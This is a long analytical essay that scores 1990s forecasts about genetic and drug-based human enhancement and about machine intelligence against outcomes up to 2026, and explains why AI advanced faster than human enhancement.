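In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He targeted CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Naturally resistant people lack the same 32 letters in both copies of the gene. He used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place and leaves the cell to repair the break. The repairs were imprecise, so neither girl got the natural 32-letter deletion. One had changes in both copies, but the other kept a working copy and was probably not protected. The editing may also have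 varied between cells in each embryo, so some of each twin's cells may differ from others.

Scientists and governments around the world condemned the experiment, according to *From Remaking Eden to CRISPR* (2026), a Prudentia Club blog article reviewing Silver's predictions. A third edited child was born in 2019. That December a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and he was released in 2022.

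In 2016 researchers reported that mice without CCR5 learned and remembered better than normal mice, so some scientists wondered whether He's experiment had affected the girls' intelligence as well as their immune systems. He said he opposed enhancement, and nobody has published evidence that the girls think differently from other children.

Silver said in 2001 that doctors would not engineer embryos until the benefits clearly outweighed the risks of a radical new technology. The benefit might have to be strong protection against all the common diseases of ageing, he suggested. He Jiankui engineered embryos for a far smaller benefit, which parents could have had more safely because standard fertility treatment already prevented a father with HIV from passing it to his children.

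Silver had also argued that governments would find reproductive technology hard to suppress, because a clinic could operate as a small business anywhere. So far, governments have been fairly successful at suppressing embryo editing. In a 2020 survey of 96 countries, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a few of them with exceptions, and none explicitly allowed it. China made it a crime in 2021. Since 2015, Congress has barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials, which amounts to a ban.

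Investors returned to the idea in 2025. Cathy Tie, a biotechnology entrepreneur, co-founded Manhattan Genomics, and the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington announced that his company, Preventive, had raised about $30 million. Both companies said they wanted to prevent inherited disease, and both planned to begin with laboratory research. Neither offered to increase intelligence. That May, three organisations representing researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on editing embryos for pregnancy.

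### What became of the "Doogie" mouse

In September 1999, Joe Tsien of Princeton and his colleagues announced that mice given extra copies of one gene learned faster. The result seemed to disprove the view that intelligence was too complicated to engineer.

The gene makes NR2B, part of a protein on brain cells called the NMDA receptor. The receptor responds only when two signals arrive close together, which lets a brain link related events, such as a sound and the shock that follows it. In young animals, the receptor contains more NR2B and stays open longer. Tsien told Leff (1999) that his team wanted to see whether extra NR2B would keep an adult brain as adaptable as a young one. The engineered mice were better at recognising objects they had seen before, finding a platform hidden under water and learning to expect a shock. Tsien named them Doogie, after a teenage genius on television.

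*Genetic enhancement of learning and memory in mice* stated that enhancing "intelligence and memory in mammals is feasible". In *Doogie Mice*, posted to the extropians' mailing list, Clark (1999) hailed a mouse "with greater intelligence than any found on Earth". Other scientists objected to the word "intelligence". The neuroscientist Eric Kandel told Time, in *Smart Genes?*, that intelligence involves many genes and many features. The University of Washington's *Mickey's Memory Maximized by Man* pointed out that the experiments had tested learning and memory, and that people with poor short-term memories can still be smart.

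In CBS News' *Scientists Engineer Smart Mice*, Stanford psychiatrist Robert Malenka said researchers would "eventually" move from mice to humans. He also warned that raising NR2B might increase the risk of stroke, because learning and stroke involve the same receptors. In 2001, researchers found that the Doogie mice were more sensitive to lasting pain. Tsien's group later produced a rat with the same change, and National Geographic's *Rat Made Supersmart* reported hopes for drugs that would act on NR2B in people with dementia.

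Nobody has given the extra gene to a person. The closest thing on sale is a magnesium supplement developed by Guosong Liu, who had worked on the Doogie project. In rats it raised NR2B and improved memory. A company-backed trial in 2016 found a benefit in 44 older adults with memory complaints, but the trial was small and did not test healthy young people. Mainstream medicine took the opposite approach with memantine, which partly blocks NMDA receptors and which American regulators approved for Alzheimer's disease in 2003.

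### Smart drugs in healthy people

Ward Dean, a doctor, and John Morgenthaler, a writer, published *Smart Drugs & Nutrients* in 1990. In the subtitle, they promised to show readers how to "increase your intelligence using the latest discoveries in neuroscience". Their claim was about products people could already get, so they gave no date by which it should come true, but later trials can test it.

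Piracetam, one of the book's main examples, became the standard "smart drug" of the decade. There was little evidence that it helped healthy people. In a 1976 experiment, 16 students learned words somewhat better after taking it for two weeks. A 2001 review for Cochrane, an organisation that evaluates medical evidence, concluded that published trials did not support using piracetam even for dementia.

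Healthy people who want to improve their cognition have since mostly used prescription drugs. Methylphenidate and amphetamine treat attention disorders, and modafinil treats excessive sleepiness. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials that gave healthy adults one of these drugs and tested them while the drug was active. Effects are in standard deviations, as in the studies of human-AI teams.

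| Drug | Effect across all tests | Largest effect on one ability |
|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 0.21 | 0.43, recall |
| Modafinil | 0.12 | 0.28, updating information held in memory |
| Amphetamine | No reliable effect | None |

An effect of 0.21 would equal about three points on an IQ scale, but these were tests of memory, attention and self-control, and the benefit lasted only until the dose wore off. Other analyses produced mostly similar results. In 2019 Alexandra Kredlow and colleagues put the effect of modafinil at 0.10. In 2015 Irena Ilieva and colleagues found that stimulants had an effect of 0.13 on working memory and 0.45 on remembering material after a delay. The effect on delayed memory could matter to a student before an exam. However, journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones, so the true effects may be smaller.

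Remembering a list is also a poor test of harder thinking. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy young adults methylphenidate, amphetamine, modafinil and a placebo on separate days. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which they were taking. Participants had to choose items of different weights and values to put in a knapsack, getting the highest total value they could within a weight limit. The task is hard because every added item changes which others will fit, and no quick rule always finds the best answer.

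On the drugs, people were more motivated, spending more time and moving more items in and out of the knapsack. But their moves were less systematic and less well chosen, and their solutions were worth slightly less on average. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on a drug. Some of that reversal could be chance, since people picked out for doing well one day usually do less well on another.

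A 2017 trial with chess players suggests that extra effort can sometimes improve performance. Andreas Franke and colleagues gave 39 players methylphenidate, modafinil, caffeine or a placebo before fast games against a computer. The drugs made players think longer about their moves, so they lost more games by running out of time, and their overall results did not clearly improve. When the researchers excluded the games lost on time, players on methylphenidate and modafinil scored better than those on the placebo.

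These drugs seem to affect how long and hard healthy people work more than how well they reason. None of the trials shows that taking them for months or years makes healthy people more intelligent.

### Verdicts

| Claim | Due | Technically possible by 2026? | Anyone measurably smarter? | Verdict | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human genes identified (Silver, 1998) | 2008 | Yes, nearly all by 2003 | Does not apply | Met | 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5 |
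| Function of every gene worked out (Silver, 1998) | 2028 at the latest | Only for some genes | Does not apply | Not yet due | None yet |
| Embryo tests for academic ability (Kitcher, 1998) | 2008 | Yes, on offer by 2024 | Not shown | Met late | 26 ÷ 10 = 2.6 |
| Embryo tests for many traits, including height (Lemonick and colleagues, 1999) | 2019 | Yes, on sale by 2025 | Not shown | Met late | 26 ÷ 20 = 1.3 |
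| Genetic enhancement of intelligence (Silver, 1999) | 2024 | By selection perhaps, by editing no | Not shown | Missed | At least 27 ÷ 25 = 1.1 |
| Cloned children (Silver, 2001) | 2011 | No confirmed case | Does not apply | Missed | At least 25 ÷ 10 = 2.5 |
| Parents compare embryos for health, looks and temperament (Silver, 1997) | 2050 | Partly | Not shown | Not yet due | None yet |
| A GenRich class (Silver, 1997) | 2350 | No | No | Not yet due | None yet |
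| Enhanced intelligence in mammals (Tsien, 1999) | No date | Better memory in mice and rats | No | Too vague to score | None |
| Drugs that increase intelligence (Dean and Morgenthaler, 1990) | No date | Small, temporary gains on some tests | Not shown | Too vague to score | None |

Silver correctly predicted that researchers would soon have a catalogue of human genes, though he was wrong about how many there are (about 20,000 that code for proteins). He and Kitcher both expected this knowledge to become useful for choosing traits much sooner than it did.

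The "missed" rating for Silver's forecast about intelligence is debatable, because it depends on whether selecting embryos counts as genetic enhancement. If it does, the forecast came true on time, since a couple in 2024 could buy an expected gain of a few IQ points. But Silver was writing about a mouse with an added gene, and his GenRich families depend on genes that no parent carries. Embryo selection can only choose among combinations of the parents' own genes, so it cannot produce the enhancements he described.

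## Machine intelligence: the dates given by Vinge, Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil

In the 1990s, forecasters also gave dates for the alternative to making people smarter, a machine more intelligent than any person. Vinge and Bostrom predicted when such a machine would exist, while Moravec and Kurzweil mainly predicted when the hardware for it would be available.

### What each of them claimed

In March 1993 Vinge wrote that people would create greater-than-human intelligence "during the next thirty years", a period that ended in 2023. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge also gave calendar dates. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and that range has not yet ended. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good had thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent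 machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that machines whose "brains" cost about $1,000 would have the necessary speed and memory in the 2020s, and that home computers would reach the speed before 2030. He expected the biggest supercomputers to be powerful enough within a decade.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) outlined a case for expecting superintelligence in the first third of the 21st century, that is, by 2033. He meant an intellect that far outdoes the most capable people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. In a 2008 postscript, he said he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

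In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's speed and memory by around 2020. In his chapter on 2029, computers routinely pass apparently valid versions of the Turing test, although people still argue about whether machines equal human intelligence. History of Information's *Alan Turing's Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* reports that in 1990 he expected computers to pass the test by around 2020, and that by 2005 he had moved the date to 2029. He must have moved it by 2002, when he made his bet with Kapor.

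### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec needed to express the brain's work in computer instructions. He started with the retina, because engineers had already written robot vision programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, roughly ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

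(MIPS stands for million instructions per second.) He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second

The second step, scaling from the retina to the whole brain by volume, is weaker. By Moravec's figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, a thousand times as many. If he had scaled by neuron count instead, his answer would have been a hundred times lower. Volume is a defensible choice, since many neurons elsewhere in the brain are larger and have more synapses, but we can't tell from the retina which ratio is right.

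Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, and it played about as well as Kasparov. That was a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no independent measurement of that fraction, so the match would have fitted a much higher or lower estimate almost as well.

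Bostrom used Moravec's figure as his lower bound. For an upper bound he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. That comes to 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations a second and got 2 × 10¹⁶. (The Christian Science Monitor printed this as 20 billion, a million times too low.)

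Vinge described a 1992 workshop where a minority thought single neurons might do far more than this. If they were right, the computers of the time could have been ten billion times too slow.

### What computers can do for the money

The comparison below uses Nvidia's RTX 5090, a home-computer graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money. It performs about 105 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations a second. Nvidia also advertises 3,352 trillion, but that figure counts very low-precision operations and holds only if the chip can skip many of them.

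| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | First supercomputer to reach it | The 2025 graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 2005 | Reaches it |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2013 | 6 to 190 times too slow |
| Bostrom's upper bound | 10¹⁷ | 2018 | 30 to 950 times too slow |

Bostrom's dates for supercomputers were very accurate. He expected them to reach his lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and his upper bound between 2015 and 2024. Kurzweil expected a supercomputer to reach his figure around 2010, which was about three years too early.

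Home computers also reached the speed Moravec forecast, and did so before the date he gave. An AI program in 1998 typically ran on 500 MIPS, so reaching the forecast speed required a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings. At the yearly doubling he saw at the time, that would have taken until about 2016. Doublings instead took an average of 18 months, so computers reached that speed in 2025, but his date was late enough to allow for the slowdown.

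Kurzweil left no room for delay. He started from $2,000 worth of neural-network chips that could do 2 billion calculations a second in 1997, and assumed that speed would double every year for 23 years. Even by Nvidia's generous count, each doubling has taken about 16 months. At that pace, the hardware he expected in 2020 would arrive around 2028.

Memory is much further behind. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes in total. The graphics card has 32 gigabytes, about 1/3,000 of that. Moravec expected memory to keep pace with speed, at one megabyte per MIPS, because it had done so throughout the history of computing.

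Matching the brain's speed also turned out to be the wrong threshold for building an intelligent machine. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, its leading language model of 2023. A computer running at the speed Moravec estimated for the brain would need more than 6,000 years to do that. The history so far supports Vinge, who thought the software would probably involve "lots of false starts" and arrive only after hardware substantially more powerful than a brain.

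### Who expected brain research to supply the design

A forecaster can get the date right but be wrong about how the event will happen, so the expected route needs a separate check.

Bostrom relied most on neuroscience. He considered the hand-written knowledge bases of the time unconvincing and proposed imitating how the brain learns. Researchers would need to discover the brain's learning rules, perhaps only two or three, and the initial structure of a newborn's cortex. He argued that this structure might be fairly simple, because one area of cortex can take over the work of another. In newborn ferrets, for example, the hearing area developed responses to visual features after researchers rerouted signals from the eyes to it. His "wild guess" was that scientists would know enough by about 2012.

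Kurzweil expected engineers to scan brain regions, work out how they function and improve on their methods. He compared this to a company taking apart a rival's product. But he also listed other techniques, including neural networks that learn from examples and programs that evolve through competition, so his route did not depend entirely on the scans. Merkle had likewise thought analysing brains might be quicker.

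Moravec used the brain only to estimate how much computing power was needed. He expected efficient programs to imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve, without copying the neurons. As programs grew, he wrote, they would learn more of their content from examples. Large computers "at the factory" would process huge training sets, and the results would be copied to many smaller machines. AI companies now do much the same, though most copies run in data centres instead of robots.

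Moravec also attributed AI's slow progress before 1990 to weak hardware. Computers in general became vastly more powerful between 1960 and 1990, he argued, but AI researchers had to use ever cheaper machines, so their programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. Bostrom repeated this argument. It correctly implied that faster hardware would revive methods that had seemed to fail, including neural networks.

### What happened instead

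Neuroscience supplied several of the founding ideas of neural networks. Trinity College's *Artificial Intelligence Time Line* begins in 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed how simple model neurons could carry out logic. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb suggested that learning strengthens the connections between neurons that are active together. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel later found that cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges in small patches of the scene. Their work inspired networks that search every part of an image for the same features. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, also drew on animal experiments.

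But modern AI learns by backpropagation, which Bostrom described as biologically unrealistic. The network produces an answer, and the software compares it with the right one. The software then works backwards through the layers, calculates how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts every connection slightly. Over millions of examples, these adjustments make the network better at the task.

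Bostrom doubted that this method had much potential, partly because he thought it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but was far too slow for larger ones. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used it to train a network with 650,000 artificial neurons on 1.2 million labelled photographs. The training took less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. In that year's main image-recognition contest, the right label was missing from the network's top five guesses 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Researchers across the field soon switched to deep learning.

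His other doubt was about where the right answers would come from, since people can't label everything. Language models avoid this problem by learning to predict the next word of existing text, which already contains the answer. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that can use any earlier word when processing each new one and that runs efficiently on many chips at once. OpenAI's GPT-3, a transformer released in 2020, had 175 billion adjustable connections and could attempt tasks that nobody had specifically trained it to do.

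Developers then added reinforcement learning. They first rewarded answers that people preferred, which helped turn language models into usable chatbots such as ChatGPT in 2022. From 2024 they also had models attempt mathematics and programming problems many times. A program checks the results, and training makes the reasoning in successful attempts more likely. This works even though a long answer may receive only a single score.

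None of these steps used a brain scan or a newly discovered learning rule of the cortex, and neuroscientists still do not agree on what the cortex's learning rules are. Bostrom's argument for the neuroscience route failed, but that route proved unnecessary, so the failure is weak evidence against his date for superintelligence.

### Turing tests in 2025 and 2026

In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a person from a machine by typed conversation. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper about imitating particular people, points out that Turing's forecast for about the year 2000 is the source of two figures, five minutes and a 70% chance of a correct identification. People often quote these as the test's pass mark, but the paper treats his actual criterion as whether judges go wrong as often as they do when a man imitates a woman.

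Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the best-known recent Turing test. According to *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses their transcripts, 284 participants each took part in eight five-minute rounds, either as a judge or as the hidden human. Judges talked to the person and the machine side by side. In *Large language models pass the Turing test*, Jones and Bergen reported that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time with the same instructions. Judges picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

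A perfect imitation would score 50%. A score of 73% means judges noticed a difference between the person and the machine but usually mistook the machine for the person.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports a Finnish test that allowed longer conversations. Thirty-six people played games of 30 to 100 minutes against ChatGPT 5.2 in May 2026, using Finnish, which is much scarcer in training data than English. The researchers had predicted that the model would fail, but 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, which misled them. Questions aimed at known weaknesses of language models seemed to work better.

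The rules made it somewhat easier for the machine to pass. The software gave the model the approximate length of the human's answer, so that judges could not identify the machine by length. The researchers counted the test as passed if judges did not do significantly better than chance, and with only 36 games, a moderate advantage could go undetected. The results are compatible with judges being right about twice as often as they were wrong.

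People can still do better than chance at telling machines from humans in other set-ups. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (*Beyond pass or fail*, 2026) had more than 3,800 people compare written answers to questions about short stories. Judges could tell GPT-5's answers from human ones, though less well than they could GPT-4's. GPT-5 was a much better judge than people were. A simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors identified the source about 92% of the time. So machines pass as human partly because human judges overlook clues. However, these were single answers, and judges could not ask follow-up questions.

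Kurzweil's bet sets a harder test. Each of three judges interviews the computer and three people, only by text, for two hours each. To win, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and be ranked at least as human as two of the three people. No published experiment has met all these conditions. *Bet 1* (2002) puts the stakes at $20,000.

Passing the Turing test would still be weak evidence that a machine is more intelligent than people. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, notes that the test rewards deception and discourages displays of superhuman ability. For example, a machine that instantly multiplied two long numbers would reveal that it was not human.

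### Longer tasks and harder problems

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses those times to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026 METR estimated a length of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

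A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, and the tasks have clear goals that a program can usually check, so the figure does not mean that the model can replace an employee for two days. METR calls any figure above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth, which is small compared with a sixtyfold increase.

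Some tests designed to challenge AI models for years have lasted only months. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the research-level mathematics problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch AI, which runs the test, corrected and shortened the problem set between the two results, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for most of the rise.

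ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of them. The best AI score was about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September the ARC Prize Foundation scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's method of managing the model's memory. It is debatable how much of the higher score is due to the model, though a user would benefit from both the model and the software.

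### Is any system generally intelligent?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in Noema in 2023 that artificial general intelligence had already arrived. Earlier AI programs did one job each, whereas language models could discuss almost any subject, work in many languages and pick up new tasks from a few examples. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared these models to ENIAC, a 1940s computer that was slow and unreliable but already general-purpose. The models have improved greatly since 2023, which strengthens the argument.

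Opponents say breadth is not enough. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compared models with a well-educated adult across ten kinds of mental ability. GPT-5 scored a little under 60% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. That total is out of date, but the complaint about memory is serious, because a person who could not retain anything from one week to the next would struggle in most jobs. Open-ended research is another weak point. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues reported that AI agents had done all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the scientists who posed the questions rejected both results. The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that GPT-6 Astra was generally intelligent.

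Much of this dispute is about what "general" means. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig have the better case if it means breadth, but their opponents have the better case if it means being able to do everything a capable adult can do, including learning on the job.

Moravec anticipated this unevenness. He imagined human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the flood to cover the peaks by about 2048. Computers did learn to prove theorems early, but although he had placed both conversation and housework skills near the top, machines could hold a conversation well before they could do ordinary housework.

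### Verdicts

| Claim | Due | Verdict | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years (Vinge, 1993) | 2023 | Missed | At least 33 ÷ 30 = 1.1 |
| The same, but no later than 2030 (Vinge, 1993) | End of 2030 | Not yet due | None yet |
| A supercomputer as fast as a brain (Moravec, 1998) | 2008 | Met in 2005 | 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7 |
| Home computers as fast as a brain (Moravec, 1998) | End of 2029 | Met in 2025 | 27 ÷ 31 = 0.9 |
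| Cheap machines with as much memory as a brain (Moravec, 1998) | End of 2029 | Not yet due | None yet |
| Brain science supplies the principles for AI (Bostrom, 1997 draft) | 2012 | Missed | At least 29 ÷ 15 = 1.9 |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom, 1998) | 2033 | Not yet due | None yet |
| A $1,000 computer matches the brain (Kurzweil, 1998) | 2020 | Missed | At least 28 ÷ 22 = 1.3 |
| Computers pass short Turing tests (Kurzweil, 1998) | End of 2029 | Met in 2025 | 27 ÷ 31 = 0.9 |
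| A computer passes the test in Kurzweil's bet (2002) | End of 2029 | Not yet due | None yet |

Both "met" verdicts for hardware depend on Moravec's estimate of the brain, which is the lowest of the three.

### What would settle Vinge's forecast by 2030

Vinge did not say how anyone would recognise greater-than-human intelligence, but he did describe a lower standard, "weak superhumanity", meaning a mind equivalent to a human one that runs much faster. AI systems already write and calculate much faster than people, so one that matched a capable person across intellectual work would meet this standard. He also expected progress to speed up greatly once such minds were driving it.

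A fair test would give AI systems and leading human research teams the same unsolved problems in a dozen fields, including some that require experiments. Both sides would have equal budgets and a year to work, and the AI systems would get no human help in choosing an approach or fixing a failed one. Referees would judge the results without knowing who had produced them. Vinge would be right if the AI systems did better in nearly every field before the end of 2030, and wrong if they still needed people to choose the approach or catch serious mistakes in most fields.

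Vinge's forecast would be hard to judge if a system beat every human team in mathematics and programming but not in biology, law or management, because its wording leaves open how broad the intelligence has to be. He also expected runaway progress, so the forecast could count as fulfilled if AI systems were designing better successors without human researchers and each generation was arriving sooner than the last.

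## Why machine intelligence advanced faster than human enhancement

Twenty of the dated forecasts about machines, brains and genes had come due by late 2026. In the table, ≥ means the ratio is a minimum because the event has not happened yet.

| Field | Met on time | Met late | Missed | Delay ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and machine intelligence | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, ≥1.1, ≥1.3 |
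| Implants | 1 | 0 | 3 | ≤1.0, ≥1.0, ≥1.0, ≥1.3 |
| Brain mapping | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.9, ≥1.0, ≥1.85 |
| Brain emulation | 0 | 0 | 2 | ≥1.3, ≥1.7 |
| Brain science as the basis for AI | 0 | 0 | 1 | ≥1.9 |
| Genes and embryos | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5, 1.3, 2.6, ≥1.1, ≥2.5 |

Three of forecasters' five claims about machines came true on time, compared with two of their fifteen claims about everything else. Those two were about implants for deaf and blind people and the catalogue of human genes, neither of which made a healthy person more capable.

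Researchers finished the gene catalogue in half the time Lee Silver allowed, which is hard to explain if biology is simply slow. A good explanation has to account for this success as well as the failures.

### Rates of improvement

The simplest explanation is that computing improved faster than the tools of brain science. Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, examined 56 studies going back to the 1950s and found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. They expected it to reach roughly 1,000 within 15 years. Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, judges that this largely came true. Laboratories now routinely record hundreds or thousands of neurons, often with Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles carrying rows of tiny electrodes.

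Newer studies show faster growth. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) fitted the trend to recordings made after 1990 and found a doubling time of 5.2 years for electrodes and 1.6 years for imaging, in which researchers film neurons altered to glow when active.

AI developers measure growth by training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* reports a similar rate, four- to fivefold a year, in a series that starts in 2010.

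| Quantity | Period measured | Time to double (or for costs to halve) | Change over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | Since 2020 | 5.2 months | 10 million-fold |
| AI chip performance per dollar | Since 2023 | 1.7 years | 54-fold |
| Cost of reading a human genome | 2001–2022 | 1.2 years | 350-fold |
| Neurons recorded at once, imaging | Since 1990 | 1.6 years | 76-fold |
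| Neurons recorded at once, electrodes | Since 1990 | 5.2 years | 3.8-fold |
| Cost of mapping one neuron | 1986–2025 | 5.3 years | 3.7-fold |

The genome row uses the US National Human Genome Research Institute's figures of about $95 million in 2001 and $500 in 2022. The last row uses estimates from Zanichelli and colleagues of $16,500 for the worm and $100 for recent zebrafish work. Because the last row compares different animals, its rate is rough.

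Training compute has grown far faster than any other measure, but two of the biological measures have kept up with chips. The cost of reading DNA fell faster than the cost of AI chips, and the number of neurons that researchers can film has grown about as fast as chip performance per dollar. Biological instruments can therefore improve quickly, but better instruments don't automatically produce smarter people. Genome reading became about 180,000 times cheaper in two decades, yet parents can so far buy only an expected gain of a few IQ points.

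Electrodes and brain mapping, which implants and uploading depend on, have improved slowly. Chipmakers made computing cheaper largely by shrinking transistors. Neuroscientists can shrink their electrodes but not the neurons, and every extra wire displaces living tissue. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (2013) estimated how far each recording method could go before reaching physical limits of this kind. Optical imaging avoids the wires, but it needs altered neurons and a clear view of them, and light does not travel far through brain tissue. It is therefore very useful in mice and fish but much less so in people.

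Several forecasters went wrong by applying computing's rate of progress to other technologies. Merkle assumed that the price of computing would fall a hundredfold each decade, which was nearly right, but the cost of mapping a neuron fell less than fourfold. At that rate, it would reach his budget of about 3 cents per neuron, in today's money, in the late 2080s. Kurzweil's forecast of brain-scanning robots depended on a similar extrapolation. Stevenson and Kording used a rate measured on neural recordings, and their forecast held up much better. If their trend continues, recording every neuron in a human brain is more than a century away, even with the faster doubling time of 5.2 years. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021), by Anne Urai and colleagues, estimated that doing the same for the smaller mouse brain was between two decades and a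 century away.

Recording more neurons also brings diminishing returns. Stevenson and Kording tested how well a model could predict one neuron's spikes from the activity of the others. When the model included the neurons' influence on each other, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number recorded, so each doubling added about the same amount. They expected accuracy to level off once a recording included most of a neuron's inputs. Language models also need ever more compute for each further gain, but at the rates in the table, compute doubles 23 times in a decade and the number of neurons recorded doubles twice.

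### Length of the trial cycle

Researchers in most fields progress by trial and error. Training a leading AI model takes months, but developers can test many ideas on small models in days. They can measure a new model's performance within hours, then copy or delete the model depending on the results.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the length of AI training runs is growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which accounts for a third of the increase in training compute. At that rate, leading runs could last a full year by about 2029, with a 90% range of 2026 to 2036. Few developers would want runs much longer than that, so this source of compute growth may soon stop. Even so, a one-year development cycle would be short by medical standards.

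Implant researchers have to wait for tissue to heal, for users to practise and for electrodes to wear out. According to *Silicon Valley new focus on brain computer interface*, scientists were implanting electrodes in the cortex of rhesus monkeys in the 1950s. The first BrainGate participant did not have his operation until 2004. Cochlear implants went from pioneering work in the 1970s to ordinary patients in only about a decade, partly because the inner ear was well understood and surgeons did not have to enter the brain.

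Genetic enhancement has the longest cycle. The first child publicly known to have been selected with polygenic scores was born in 2020 and will be an adult in 2038. In the 28 years from 1998 to 2026, a laboratory could complete 56 consecutive six-month AI training runs or follow five successive groups of implant users for five years each, while parents could raise one generation of selected children to adulthood.

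AI researchers could rerun a program overnight in 1975, but they still made slow progress for decades. Moravec blamed their computers, which stayed at about 1 MIPS. The short cycle between trials became an advantage once each new trial could be much larger than the last.

### Regulation or biology

A supporter of enhancement might say that regulators rather than biology made the cycle so long. Nobody needs a licence to train a language model, whereas an implant company needs permission before its first surgery. Drug regulators approve treatments for illnesses, so a company with a pill for healthy people has no obvious route to approval. Most countries that have a policy on edited embryos forbid using them to start a pregnancy.

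Animal research suggests how much these rules matter. Researchers need approval for animal experiments too, but they may operate on healthy brains, alter genes and breed from the results. Recordings can also last for much of an animal's life. The neuroscientist Anna Lebedeva told the Simons Foundation (2021) that she had recorded from some mice with Neuropixels probes for more than 300 days.

Rules about enhancing humans do not seem to have been the main obstacle, because progress in enhancing laboratory animals has also been limited. There has been time for more than a hundred generations of mice since Tsien's Doogie mice of 1999, but laboratories have produced only mice and rats that do better on certain tests of learning and memory. In 2011 Theodore Berger and colleagues reported that a memory prosthesis helped rats, including rats with normal memory, remember which lever they had pressed.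 The prosthesis enhanced healthy animals, but only at one simple task.

Selective breeding has had similar results. From the 1920s the psychologist Robert Tryon bred rats for about twenty generations according to how few mistakes they made in a maze. His "maze-bright" rats became much better at the maze. In 1949 Lloyd Searle gave them other tests and found that they were not better learners in general.

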